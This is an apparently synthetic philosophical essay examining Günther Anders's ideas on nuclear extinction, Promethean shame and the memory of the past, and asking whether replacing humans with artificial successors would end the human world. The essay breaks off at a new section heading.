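# The end of the human world and the end of the world as such: extinction, and replacement by artificial successors

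## Günther Anders and what "the end of the world" can mean

In ordinary speech, the end of the world is a catastrophe that destroys everything, or at least every living thing, and leaves no successors. Writers on technology have also described a different event, in which artificial beings replace humans and take over their resources. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be a loss if the replacements were better than us. Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher who devoted much of his work to the atomic bomb, is relevant to this dispute. Brewer (2026) reports in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* that philosophers concerned with extinction and existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future for good) are now rediscovering him.

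Anders grew up as Günther Stern, the son of the psychologist William Stern, and began to use the name Anders, German for "different", around 1930. He completed his doctorate at Freiburg in 1923 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a method that starts from how things appear in experience. He also studied with Martin Heidegger, in whose seminar he met Hannah Arendt, his first wife and later a major political theorist. According to *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026), he fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, spent fourteen years in exile in the United States from 1936, and lived in Vienna from 1950. According to an essay on Anders in the journal *Historical Materialism*, he saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a "zero hour", the moment when humanity discovered that it could annihilate itself. He became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons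 and for years exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, a pilot who had flown in support of the Hiroshima mission.

His main work is *The Obsolescence of the Human*. The first volume, published in German in 1956, consists of four long essays. One is about what he called Promethean shame, the shame people feel at being born and faulty when they compare themselves with the perfect things they have made. The others deal with radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and people's blindness to the threat of nuclear annihilation. A second volume followed in 1980, and a planned third never appeared. The first full English translation of the first volume, by Christopher John Müller, came out in December 2025. The publisher's description, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025), advertised the book as a vision of a "world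 without us". Anders also collected ten of his essays, manifestos and lectures on the bomb, along with a fable, in a 1972 book that was retitled *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Atomic Threat") in 1981. As *Endzeitstimmungsbild* (Dries and Walker, 2023) points out, the book came too late, because the anti-nuclear movement he had helped to shape was already over.

Anders thus worried both that people would destroy themselves and that they would come to prefer their products to their own kind. Robert Bellafiore, editor-in-chief at the Foundation for American Innovation, draws a distinction from these two worries in an essay for the magazine Compact. The foundation reposted the opening as *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (September 10, 2026). Bellafiore writes that Anders warned of "the end of the human world" as well as "the end of the world as such". He describes the human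 world as "the world inhabited by proper humans, in all their fragility and glory", and contrasts it with "some perfect but lifeless successor".

This wording is Bellafiore's reading of Anders and includes no quotation from him. Later sections check it against Anders's own texts. The sentence closes a passage in which Bellafiore applies Promethean shame to present-day matters, from cosmetic surgery to the hope of fusing with artificial intelligence. As a claim about value, the sentence is very compressed. "Proper" implies, without argument, that humans rank above whatever might follow them. "Lifeless" could mean that the successor is not a living organism, or that it is not conscious, which is a far more serious charge. "World" has several meanings, some of which have nothing to do with people.

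### Four things that can end

"The end of the world" can mean the end of at least four things: the planet, the life on it, the human species or the human world. People discussing nuclear weapons easily shift from one meaning to another. Bellafiore writes that since 1945 we have had the power "to destroy the entire world". Dawsey quotes a weaker claim from Anders's 1956 volume, that "humanity can be killed as a whole". A nuclear war might kill all humans but leave the planet, with bacteria and insects still living on it.

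*Homo sapiens* is extinct when none of its members is left alive, whether or not anything follows them. A dead planet and a planet full of thriving machines would therefore both count as human extinction, and anyone who calls extinction the worst possible outcome has not yet said whether they mean both.

The four depend on one another, mostly in one direction. If the Earth broke apart, the life on it would go too, including the human species, along with everything people have built, unless some people had settled on another planet. Arendt considered that possibility in 1958. She called emigration from the Earth the most radical change in the human condition that anyone could imagine, but she thought the emigrants would still be human. The reverse doesn't hold, since the species could die out while other life carried on. Whether the human world could end while people were still alive is harder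 to say, and the answer depends on what a world is.

### What makes something a world

In *Being and Time* (1927) Heidegger held that being in a world "belongs essentially" to Dasein, his term for the kind of being that we are. Cerbone (2026), in *Heidegger on Being-in-the-World*, takes this to mean that having a world is not optional for us. In the chapter *Being-in-the-World in General as the Basic State of Dasein* Heidegger explains "in" as residing somewhere and being familiar with it, which has little to do with location. Cerbone gives an example from Heidegger's lectures of 1919. Students who walk into a lecture hall see the place where the lecturer stands, rather than a brown box whose use they then have to work out. They can do so because they already know their way around classrooms and universities. A world, on this view, is the whole web of meaning and use from which each thing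 gets its sense, rather than a very large object that contains all the others. If everybody died tonight, the lectern would still be in the hall tomorrow, but there would be nobody left to understand it as a lectern.

Arendt gave more weight to the things themselves. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she separates the world from the earth and from nature. The world is what people have made, together with the affairs that go on among those who live in it. It lies between them like a table between the people sitting around it, connecting them and keeping them apart. The world also has to outlast them. People enter the common world at birth and leave it at death, so they share it with the dead and with those still to come.

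People have to maintain that permanence. Arendt writes that a discarded chair will turn back into wood, and the wood will rot into the soil. She was less certain that the human artifice as a whole must decay too, since each generation can replace what has worn out. But she thought that if these objects did not shape human lives, they would be "a heap of unrelated articles, a non-world". A common world also requires plurality, in her view, meaning that many people see the same things from different positions. She thought it ends once people see it "only under one aspect", and that tyranny and mass society could both bring this about while everyone was still alive.

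Anders disagreed with Heidegger. As Bolin (2024) reconstructs his view in *Unworldliness*, an animal's instincts fit its surroundings, so it finds what it needs there. Human beings are born with weak instincts and no particular surroundings that suit them, so they build a world over the one they find and can always change it again. For Anders, then, nothing guarantees that people have a world. He used the phrase "people without a world" for those who must live in a world that their labour produces but that is not their own.

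If Arendt or Anders is right, the human world can end before the species does, but if Heidegger is right it cannot, because any people still alive have a world of some sort, however impoverished. Their accounts also bear on whether artificial beings could have a world. Heidegger's definition describes a way of existing and names no biological species, so it does not rule them out. Arendt's is harder to satisfy, because she ties the world to birth and death, and she writes that action would be a needless luxury if people were "endlessly reproducible repetitions of the same model". A million successors copied from one template might be conscious and still lack the plurality she requires. Successors who differed from one another would come closer, though it is unclear what would count as birth among them.

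To compare cases, we can define the human world as the shared setting of things, institutions, memories and relationships in which mortal, fallible people live. By this definition, it cannot outlast those people, whatever comes after them. This choice of definition does not show that the end of the human world would be bad. A defender of replacement can accept it and argue that something better would take the human world's place.

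### Six test cases

Six imagined futures help distinguish the four things. A being is conscious, in the sense that matters for two of them, if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. "Open" means that the case does not specify the point.

| Case | What happens | Planet survives? | Life survives? | Human species survives? | Human world survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
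| Barren Earth | All life is gone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Earth without humans | Humans are gone; other life continues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Automated Earth | Humans are gone; machines maintain themselves and nothing in them is conscious | Yes | Open | No | No |
| Conscious successors | Humans are gone; artificial beings who have experiences flourish and remember human history | Yes | Open | No | No, though memories and things may pass on |
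| Gradual change | Each generation alters itself until nothing human is left, without any killing | Yes | Open | Not in the end | Not in the end |
| Humans without control | People are alive, but machines run everything that shapes their lives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The planet survives in all six, because its destruction would determine too many of the other entries at once. The entries for life are open wherever artificial beings take over, since plants and animals might survive alongside them or lose their habitats to them. Someone who values forests and whales for their own sake will want to know which happens before comparing an automated Earth with an Earth without humans.

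Several of the cases are most useful in pairs. Barren Earth and Earth without humans differ only in whether other life remains, so anyone who finds the first worse must think that non-human life has some value. Automated Earth and conscious successors differ in whether anyone is there to experience anything, but the conscious successors also flourish and remember human history. A reader who prefers their future may therefore be responding to the memory as much as to the consciousness. Memory is especially important for Anders, who thought that human extinction would undo the past as well as the future. To test consciousness alone, one would have to imagine successors who have experiences but know nothing of us.

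The automated Earth is also a hard case for anyone who identifies the human world with its buildings and tools. Machines could keep every library dry and every street lit for thousands of years, and the objects would escape the fate of Arendt's discarded chair. On her account they would still be a non-world, because nobody would be living among them. Heidegger's account gives the same result, since the machines, if nothing in them is conscious, do not understand a library as a library. (Someone who thinks that use alone is enough for meaning could resist this, and say that a machine which shelves books correctly has all the understanding the task requires.)

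Bellafiore's two ends do not cover every case in the table. Barren Earth is the end of the world as such, if that means the end of all life. The automated Earth has a "lifeless successor" in both senses of "lifeless", provided that its machines are not living organisms. The conscious successors are lifeless only in the sense that they are not organisms, and calling them lifeless without that qualification would wrongly suggest that they are not conscious. Earth without humans fits neither description, because the human world is gone but other life continues and no successor has arrived.

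If humans are replaced gradually, the species is gone by the end, but there may be no generation whose parents were human and whose children were not. Each generation inherits the institutions and memories of the one before and alters them a little, as generations have always done. If the outcome is a loss, it happens at no particular time and may have no victim. Someone who opposes replacement because killing is wrong cannot object to gradual change on that ground, and has to say what else is wrong with it.

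In the case of humans without control, everyone is alive, and the dispute is over the world they live in. A follower of Heidegger would say that these people have a world, because they can find their way around in it and things mean something to them. Arendt's answer would depend on whether they still share lasting things and see them from different positions, or merely consume what the machines deliver. Anders described workers and the unemployed under capitalism as people without a world. That description would also fit humans without control if the machines had arranged everything for purposes other than the humans' own.

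## Why Anders thought human extinction would undo the past

A nuclear war that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from being born. Anders thought it would undo the past as well. He argued this in two short texts. *Reflections on the H Bomb* appeared in the American magazine Dissent in spring 1956, translated by Norbert Guterman, and corresponds to part of the essay on the bomb in *The Obsolescence of the Human*. *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) is a list of things to tell oneself on waking each morning. If he was right, extinction is terrible in large part because nobody would be left to remember, so it matters a great deal whether a successor would remember us.

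### Three chapters of history

In 1956 Anders proposed dividing all history into three chapters, captioned "All men are mortal", "All men are exterminable" and "Mankind as a whole is exterminable".

Anders thought the Second World War had turned "All men are mortal", the stock truism of logic textbooks, into an understatement. So many Europeans died by violence that a man who died of old age seemed to have shirked the common fate. In the extermination camps, natural death disappeared. Anders imagines the old sentence over the entrance to the gas chambers, in place of the sign for showers, and supposes that victims and guards alike would have jeered at it. He thought "All men are exterminable" fitted the camps better.

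The last caption, "Mankind as a whole is exterminable", came with the bomb. It differs in logic as well as wording from the earlier "All men are exterminable". The earlier caption means, of each person, that somebody could kill him. The later one means that somebody could kill everyone. In symbols, with K(x) for "someone kills x" and ◇ for "it is possible that", the earlier claim is ∀x ◇K(x) and the later one is ◇∀x K(x). The later claim does not follow from the earlier, just as it does not follow from the fact that any ticket in a lottery could win that they could all win.

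A drawback of the scheme is that, as Pollmann (2024) observes in *The Second Death*, it made the mass murder in the German camps a mere "pre-history" of a final catastrophe that has not happened.

A year later Anders broadened the word "mankind" further, to include people "spread over the provinces of time". On this definition, whoever kills the humanity of today also kills the dead and those still to come. A war could clearly deprive the unborn of a future, but it is much harder to see what it could do to the dead.

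### An end with nothing after it

Long before 1945, people expected the world to end, but they nearly always expected something better to follow. In the essay *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, published in English in 2019, whose title refers to the kingdom of God, Anders writes that we now have to think about a "naked apocalypse", a downfall that does not lead to a new and better state.

Anders argues that older ways of thinking about the end don't prepare us for this one, because nearly all of them expected something to come after it, whereas we expect "nothing at all". Believers in progress kept the kingdom from the Christian scheme but dropped the apocalypse, because they thought the better future was always arriving. Communists kept both, with the revolution as the apocalypse and the classless society as the kingdom. Even the nihilists, who wanted to destroy God and the accepted values, never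 doubted that the world would go on. The only exceptions Anders allows are the natural philosophers who speculated about heat death, the state of maximum entropy in which the universe would run down.

He adds that we would cause this end ourselves and that the danger will never pass, because nobody can unlearn how to make the bomb. We may postpone the end again and again, but throughout the time we gain we will still be able to cause it.

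### The argument from memory

Before the bomb, in Anders's account, each person was mortal "within a larger whole, the human world". People did not have to reckon with the death of this whole, even though nobody explicitly claimed that it was immortal, so they could try to live on through fame. Anders thought they had little chance of succeeding. He compared the famous to passengers on a ship in the *Arabian Nights* who enjoyed the highest reputation on board, while nobody on land knew that the ship existed. He still thought that even this kind of fame was better than what we have today.

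The phrase "the human world" therefore comes from Anders, at least in his translator's English, and not from Bellafiore. Pollmann quotes a passage that is closer to Bellafiore's distinction, from the theses on the atomic age that Anders left with student protesters in Berlin in 1959. In it, Anders asks people to imagine as non-existent "the world itself, at least our human world". But he seems to make the distinction only to tone down an overstatement, and neither passage contrasts the human world with a successor.

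The argument about the past runs roughly as follows.

1. Each person dies, but until now has died within a human world that goes on.
2. What a person did or suffered lasts after death only if someone remembers it.
3. If humanity perishes "leaving no memory in any being", nobody remembers anything.
4. Nothing that anyone did or suffered would then last.
5. A past that nobody remembers does not differ from a past that never took place.
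6. So after human extinction, nothing will have been.

Anders says the past is already dead in the ordinary sense, because it no longer exists. Extinction would force it "to die a second time", since it would no longer even count as the past. The complaint in Ecclesiastes that there is nothing new under the sun would give way to "Nothing ever was", which no one would record and therefore no one would challenge.

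Anders does not always draw the same conclusion. In 1956 he writes that everything "will have been in vain", which is a claim about value. In 1957 he writes that the past will be "as though it had never been", which is a comparison and may mean only that nobody will be able to tell the difference. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom* he says that the mere possibility of the end strips the past of its history and perhaps "de-ontologizes" it, a word he apologises for. This last claim is about what has existed, and it needs much more support than the other two.

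### Whether a forgotten event still happened

Taken literally, the claim about existence is hard to believe. If a war broke out in 1618, it will always be true that a war broke out in 1618, whether or not anyone knows about it. Standard tense logic has an axiom for this, p → GPp (if p is the case, then it will always be the case that p was the case). Even if someone rejected the axiom and held that the past is real only so far as it has left effects in the present, much of the human past would survive extinction, because a barren Earth would still have mine shafts and bomb craters.

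Anders reaches his conclusion through a claim about knowledge. He writes in 1957 that a forgotten past and a future that never arrives are two kinds of nothingness, and that they will melt into one because there will be no one to tell them apart. But things can differ even if nobody can tell them apart. For most of the Earth's history there was nobody to remember anything in the sense Anders needs, yet the dinosaurs lived and died, and they would have done so even if no one had ever evolved to dig up their bones.

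The premise about memory also has an awkward consequence for people who are already dead. Nobody remembers a child who died in a fourteenth-century village and whose name appears in no register. If what she did and suffered lasts only as long as someone remembers it, she died her second death centuries ago, and it didn't take a bomb to cause it.

Anders has a possible answer in Pollmann's translation from the German book, where he asks how what has been would differ from what has never been once there is nobody "who could remember". On this wording, it is enough that someone could, in principle, find out, as an archaeologist might by opening the child's grave. This covers some of the forgotten dead, though surely not all, since many have left no trace that anyone could ever recover.

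Anders may have meant these sentences as warnings rather than metaphysics. Pollmann reports that he described the exaggerated assertions in his Berlin theses as "written down so that they would not come true". He used the same method in his 1961 fable "The Mourned Future", in which Noah cannot persuade his neighbours that the flood is coming, so he goes out into the street in mourning for the dead of tomorrow. *Transcendence of the Negative*, an article on Anders and apocalyptic theology, quotes a speech in which the speaker says he mourns in advance because after the flood no one will be alive to remember, and nothing will distinguish the dead from those who mourn them. The speech makes sense without the claim that the past will cease to have existed, and even conflicts with it, because there would be no one to mourn if the dead had never lived.

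### Whether it would all have been in vain

These objections don't refute the claim about value, since something can have happened and still have been pointless. In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel responds to a similar worry, that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He answers that, by the same token, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then. He adds that if easing someone's pain today is not worth doing for its own sake, it is unclear how its mattering in a million years could make it worth doing.

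Nagel was writing about absurdity, and Anders feared an end that might come tomorrow, but the reply still applies to much of what Anders thought extinction would make vain. His list includes love, hope and comfort. A nurse who comforted a dying man in 1916 succeeded, and no later event can change that. But some efforts are aimed at the future, and extinction would defeat those. A doctor who spends her life on a vaccine for the next generation has worked in vain if there is no next generation.

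Anders's argument also applies no matter when humanity dies out. He mentions the extinction of the sun as well as heat death, so he knew that humanity might end without a war. If everything is in vain once no memory is left, and humanity will die out sooner or later, then everything is in vain already. Preventing a nuclear war would only delay extinction. Anders obviously thought the delay was worth fighting for. To explain why, he would have to say that lives matter while people are living them, which is close to Nagel's reply.

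Nagel's reply leaves open how much our present concerns depend on expecting other people to live after us. Samuel Scheffler took up that question in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means other people living on after one's own death. In his doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler expects that most of us would be horrified and lose interest in many of the things we now do. Some of the horror might be grief for the children and friends the asteroid would kill.

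His infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, rules out that explanation. Nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years, but everyone still alive will live out their natural life. Scheffler thinks the effect on people would still be much the same. Cancer research would lose most of its point, and he suspects that art and scholarship would lose some of their appeal too, though their goals lie less obviously in the future. He concludes that our confidence in the worth of what we do depends, far more than we realise, on the existence of later people we will never meet.

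This is a conjecture about how people would react. In a commentary in the same book, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that many things would still be important to us even if nobody came after us. Anders's complaints about his contemporaries also fit the conjecture poorly. He thought they lived under the threat of extinction and felt almost nothing, in an "Age of inability to fear". The difference may be that his contemporaries faced only a possible end, while the people in Scheffler's scenarios know it is coming.

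Even if the conjecture is correct, it supports Anders's starting point, that people need a larger whole in which to live and die, more than his conclusion. The loss that Scheffler describes falls on people who expect humanity to end. The villagers of the fourteenth century expected others to follow them, and others did, so an extinction in 2100 would not weaken the confidence with which they ploughed their fields.

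Schell (1982) had described almost the same case as the infertility scenario some thirty years earlier in *The Fate of the Earth*. In his version, someone releases a substance that sterilises everybody and does no other harm. Nobody dies any sooner, but humanity eventually dies out. Schell compares this with a war that kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who might one day repopulate the Earth. The two cases show that the death of everyone now alive and the cancellation of all future generations are separate losses, although a nuclear extinction would cause both at once.

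Anders used the expression "second death" to mean that the past dies again when mankind does. Schell later used it to mean that the species dies in addition to the people in it, and that what is lost lies in the future. He admits that this loss does not seem to happen to anybody, because the dead cannot suffer it and the unborn do not exist. He answers that the living suffer it beforehand, as a shadow over their lives, which is close to what Scheffler argued later.

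Schell thought that beauty "goes to waste" without a beholder, although he allowed that things might keep their worth with nobody there to appreciate it, and he did not think that human extinction would cast doubt on the existence of the physical world. He also thought that the worst crimes destroy the people who could have responded to them. When killers destroy an entire community, few people remain to mourn the victims, punish or forgive the killers, or remember what happened, and if all of humanity is destroyed, no one remains to do so. Schell's view keeps what is most convincing in Anders's argument, because it counts the absence of any response as part of the loss without requiring the past to vanish.

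### Successors who remember us

Anders's condition is that no memory is left "in any being", which includes non-human beings. Conscious successors who knew human history would remember us, so the argument from memory gives no reason to object to them. The passengers he describes had no one on land who had heard of their ship, but these successors would know about us.

This argument relies heavily on a phrase in a translation. The wording that Pollmann translates as "nobody who could remember" less clearly includes artificial successors, because a reader may doubt that an artificial being is somebody. But a successor who has experiences and looks back on human history seems to qualify, unless "somebody" simply means a human, and Anders does not say that it does.

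The condition also gives strange results in other cases. Flourishing artificial beings who had never heard of us would fail it as completely as a barren Earth, although most people would think their future better than a dead planet. Surviving humans who had lost every trace of their history would come close to failing it too. But an elephant might remember her keeper for years after humans were gone, and taken literally, the condition would then be met. Anders must have meant the memory of a history, which elephants do not have. Whatever exactly he meant, the being who remembers need not be human.

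Defenders of replacement expect something good to follow humanity's end, so replacement as they imagine it is not a naked apocalypse either. It resembles the older scheme of an end followed by a kingdom, but Christians expected to enter the kingdom themselves, and revolutionaries hoped that workers would live in the classless society. Admirers of artificial successors expect human beings to disappear and strangers to enjoy the result. Anders objected to an end with nothing after it, so his objection does not apply to this kind of replacement. Opponents would need other grounds, such as the killing of the people who are to make way, or a reason to care about humanity in particular.

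Schell offers one such ground. The future human generations he wanted to protect would never be born, even if conscious successors replaced us. He also warned that when people picture the world after extinction, they mistakenly imagine an intelligence that observes the event and measures our loss, and so they have "covertly manufactured a survivor". With conscious successors, there would be a real survivor. But Schell noticed that the imagined observer tends to have "suspiciously human characteristics", and the same may be true of the successors people find it comforting to imagine. Actual successors may know every date in our history and care about none of it. They would still satisfy Anders's condition, which requires only memory.

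### Records that nobody reads

The automated Earth is a harder case, because its unconscious machines might preserve every archive and newspaper, repair damaged files and translate old languages into newer codes. Whether that amounts to memory depends partly on which of Anders's sentences one follows. "Any being" might include a machine. The 1957 text is stricter, because it describes a past "remembered by no one" melting into nothingness, and an automated Earth would have no one to remember it. The line about Ecclesiastes suggests otherwise, since a complete archive would be excellent evidence against "Nothing ever was", even with nobody there to use it.

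Anders would probably have denied that the machines remember. In 1956 he wrote scornfully about the computers to which people had handed their decisions. He says that responsibility, when shifted onto such a device, becomes "a mere response". He could have said in the same spirit that memory, when handed over to a device, becomes mere storage. When we say that a library preserves the memory of a war, we mean that someone can learn about the war by reading there.

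The archive would at least keep that possibility open, which matters because the phrase "nobody who could remember" concerns whether remembering is possible. Schell thought it barely conceivable that some gifted new animal might study the traces of our self-destruction to try to work out what went wrong. If such an animal or a conscious machine appeared on the automated Earth, it would find nearly everything preserved. Until then, our history would be like that of the dinosaurs before there was anyone to study fossils.

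But if the past survives as long as someone might later read its traces, a barren Earth with ruins and a few legible inscriptions would also preserve it, though less fully. Nearly every way for humanity to end would then leave the past intact, including most of the nuclear wars that Anders feared. To keep his argument, he would have to require a being who actually remembers, and the automated Earth would not meet that requirement however complete its archives were. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, could still count the machines as remembering if they answered questions about the past and corrected one another's mistakes. By Anders's standard, the machines would then preserve the past, even though none of them had ever experienced anything.

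## Promethean shame: why people come to prefer made things to born ones

The argument from memory doesn't explain why anyone would want a successor. Anders offers an explanation in the opening essay of *The Obsolescence of the Human*, on Promethean shame. In Greek myth, Prometheus is the Titan who shaped humans from clay and stole fire for them, and he had long stood for pride in what people can make. Anders thought this pride had turned into shame.

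### The man who hid his hands

*Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (Anders, 1956), the German original of the book, opens with diary entries Anders wrote in California in March 1942. He had joined a guided tour of a technology exhibition with a friend he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, stopped talking and put his hands behind his back. Anders, by then watching T. instead of the exhibits, thought he was ashamed of having brought his hands, such clumsy and outdated tools, among such refined machines. T. did not speak again until long after they had left.

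Anders thought T. was ashamed of having been born. Engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail, while T. owed his existence to the blind, uncalculated and very old process of procreation and birth. He was therefore also ashamed of himself, the faulty result of that process.

Anders distinguishes this shame from the pride of the nineteenth-century self-made man, who wanted to owe everything to himself and nothing to God or nature. T. would not have minded being made by someone else. He was troubled that nobody had made him at all, which put him below every product in the room. Anders compares this to what Augustine called the confusion of maker and made, the error of worshipping a created thing in place of its creator. In T.'s case the creator was his own species, so the honour he paid the machines was due to himself. Anders adds a legend from Molussia, a country he invented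 for his fables. The god Bamba created the mountains and then made himself invisible for ever, because he was ashamed of not being one of them.

When Anders read these entries aloud, he met three objections. The first was that we built the machines ourselves and should be proud of them. He replied that hardly anyone is entitled to that "we". A few inventors and researchers are, but everyone else meets the machines as goods that they can or cannot afford. Even factory workers find no trace of themselves in the finished product, because the work has been split into too many steps. Anders writes that a man who sees a computing machine for the first time marvels at what it can do and feels half spooked and half ashamed, instead of congratulating humanity. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) quotes the writer Nicholas Carr, who thinks this is one of the more perceptive descriptions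 of how people react to generative AI.

The second objection was that nobody had ever observed this shame. Anders answered that ashamed people hide, then become ashamed of their shame and hide that too, by acting indifferent or even brazen. His example was the bikini, which he attributed to Americans' fear of seeming puritanical. This reply makes the diagnosis very hard to test, because if both silence and brazenness are signs of shame, little that T. could have done at the exhibition would have counted against it.

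The third objection is that T. was merely one more example of people being turned into things, which critics of industry had been discussing for a century. Anders thought the case was new because T. was ashamed of *not* being a thing. In Anders's metaphor, T. had deserted to the machines' camp. He judged himself by the machines' standards and despised himself, in the English version that Desperado Philosophy reproduces, "in the same way that things would despise him if they could".

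Anders illustrates Promethean shame with make-up. He says the young women he observed felt undressed with unpainted fingernails because their nails had to have the same polished finish as the tools they handled. A review in Public Discourse objects that a woman who wants to look attractive to someone she loves is not necessarily turning herself into goods for sale. People also painted their faces thousands of years before factories existed, so the example proves little about machines.

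### The body as a faulty construction

Anders found better evidence in an American air force instructor's remark to his cadets that the human being, measured by his tasks, was a "faulty construction". Anders concedes that machines beat us in strength, speed and precision, and that our thinking compares badly with computers', but he objects to the word "construction". Nobody constructed human beings, so only someone who already sees everything as a device can think them badly constructed. The instructor was treating the pilot as an ill-fitting part of the aircraft rather than as its rival.

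Anders imagines the instructor arguing that machines are more flexible than people, in reply to the objection that machines are rigid while people are flexible and free. Engineers redesign their machines every day, but a rocket builder has practically the same body as a cave dweller. The next aircraft could fly higher if the pilot could stand it. Icarus falls today because his body fails, even though the wax on his wings holds. If he could throw himself off as ballast, the wings could conquer the sky. Anders also compares modern man to a lame father who is stuck in bed and worries that he is ruining the careers of his gifted children.

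These images bring the essay closest to the idea of a successor. At the exhibition T. wanted to exist as a machine. To wish for replacement, he would have to want machines to exist without him. A father who thinks his children would go further without him is moving from the first wish toward the second.

Anders's contemporaries first tried something less drastic, which he calls by the English term "human engineering". Trainers put a volunteer in a freezing chamber, a low-pressure chamber or a centrifuge to find the most his body can bear. They train him until he can bear it fairly well, then raise the limit slightly. They want a body that suits a particular machine, whereas medicine aims for a healthy one, and the next machine will need a different body. Anders thinks this reverses supply and demand. Advertisers at least pretend that the customer needs the product, but here the machine has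 the need and people supply their bodies to meet it.

Anders likens the experiments to the painful rites by which some peoples admit adolescents to adulthood, with machines now in the place of the adults. The successful candidate can perform one operation at a given height and speed, and the rest of him is a by-product his trainers tolerate. He calls this the climax of dehumanization, because people now work hard to bring about a condition that earlier critics thought industry had forced on them.

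Machines, like even the cheapest factory goods, have another advantage over us in that they can be replaced with identical copies. Bellafiore, in Compact, explains this through Anders's phrase "industrial Platonism". For Plato, individual horses die while the form of the horse is eternal. Similarly, individual light bulbs burn out while their design survives, and the owner can screw in another of the same model. Mass products thereby attain "a kind of ersatz immortality", as Bellafiore puts it, and we are ashamed because nobody could replace us in that way.

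This is a strange thing to envy, since a new bulb does nothing for the old one. Humans already have something similar, because the species goes on when its members die, but we lack a stock of identical, interchangeable copies. If a copy could replace a person without loss, nobody would have reason to miss that person. But the comparison with products may affect how people see the species. Anyone who thinks of humanity as one model in a series will expect a better model to follow and the old one to go out of production. In an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center, the philosopher Babette Babich asks what to do with the old iPhone when the new one arrives, and observes that some owners already have two or three in a drawer.

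People can also defer to machines when making decisions. In the Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, Babich recalls Anders's example of General Douglas MacArthur, whose strategic decisions in the Korean War supposedly passed to an "electronic brain". The machine was meant to consider all the data, or at least, as Anders stressed, all the data that people could feed into it. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951 after an open quarrel over the conduct of the war, so the story is safer as an illustration than as history. It illustrates well that anything people cannot enter as data has no effect on the machine's result.

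Shame is part of a wider condition that Anders called the Promethean gap (*Gefälle* in German, which some translators render as "gradient"). He meant the growing distance between people and their products, as people become able to produce more than they can imagine or feel. "We can make hydrogen bombs but are insufficiently able to imagine the consequences", he writes in the English version that Dawsey quotes, and adds that we can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but cannot mourn them. He mentions a pilot who had helped to devastate cities, tried after the war to take in what he had done, and fled to a monastery. A year later the newspapers reported that he still had not grasped it. Anders finds the same gap between what we know and what our conscience registers, and between the machine and the human body, which is where the instructor's cadets fell short.

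### From computing machines to artificial intelligence

Several writers have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence and to transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body through technology. Elke Schwarz's *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) discusses the stories in which people describe AI as a miracle or a horror that nobody can master, while a superior proxy gradually replaces the human. Schwarz uses Anders to return attention to the responsibility of those who produce the technology, and argues that people must exercise their moral imagination or lose the capacity for responsibility. Her argument holds engineers answerable for what they build, whether or not the successor is worse than us.

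Babich applies Promethean shame to Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to a union of humans with digital technology. In her essay for the Hannah Arendt Center, she argues that Anders described the same hope in a darker tone fifty years earlier. Transhumanists now say "enhance" where he wrote of people trying to improve themselves in imitation of their instruments. In her essay for the Political Theology Network, she writes that when we face ChatGPT, or even a spell checker, we go blank and defer almost automatically to what we assume is faster and more accurate than we are. This deference is easy to observe, but it need not involve shame, because a spell checker usually does spell better than the person using it.

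Bellafiore applies the idea to the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours and, for some futurists, when we can merge with it. He suggests in Compact that posthumanists are trying to cure their shame by first making it worse. They build greater and greater machines and look poorer beside them, until the merger ends the comparison. He quotes Anders's description of the human engineer's attitude as "arrogant self-degradation". Bellafiore also notes that Anders thought people were ashamed of something they couldn't change, whereas life extension, artificial wombs and genetic screening may now let them change it. But someone who merges with a machine hopes to be there afterwards, so Bellafiore's account explains the hope of becoming something better more easily than a willingness to be replaced by it.

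Motives other than shame could produce the same conduct. T. may have been silent because he was impressed, and many visitors to exhibitions keep their hands behind their backs to avoid touching anything. A pilot who trains in a centrifuge probably wants to avoid passing out in the air. People wanted to live for ever long before there were mass-produced goods to envy. Alberto Toscano's *The Promethean Gap* finds both abasement before the machine and aspiration towards it across the political spectrum of modernism, and aspiration is often plain ambition. The software developer Manton Reece, quoted in the blog post *Fear of AI is nothing new*, thinks that people who see only their present work being replaced will miss "a thousand ideas that could improve people's lives in small ways". He is thinking about what he could do with the machine and doesn't seem to be comparing himself with it.

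Money is another motive. Dawsey objects that Anders blames mechanization for this shame and leaves out capitalism. A worker who wishes his body could keep up with the assembly line may simply fear losing his job, and the owner who replaces him with a robot may want to save on wages. Babich herself notes that Kurzweil is in the business of selling technology.

Anders could answer that ambition and greed are disguised shame, but then he would again be treating every possible observation as support for his view. A fairer way to tell the motives apart may be to ask whether a person is content for the machine to remain a tool. An ambitious person is satisfied with a powerful machine that does what she wants. Bellafiore notes that a person with Promethean shame still feels humiliated by a machine that remains separate from her, however useful it is. Someone who would happily use the machine and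 then switch it off is therefore probably not ashamed before it.

It is also unclear how far machines cause the shame. According to the essay on Anders in *Historical Materialism*, he was already writing before his exile about a "shame of origin", which a being feels on finding that he did not bring himself into existence. That shame did not depend on machines. Perhaps the machines at the exhibition only gave an older discomfort a new object. The encyclopedia article *Günther Anders* reports that he later doubted whether Promethean shame exists. Even in 1956 he warned readers that he was exaggerating on purpose, as a microscope does, because some changes in people are too slight or unfinished to see at their natural size. He described the change as complete when it might only have begun. Exaggerating in this way can help people notice a change, but it doesn't show how many of them feel the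 shame.

### What the origin of a wish can prove

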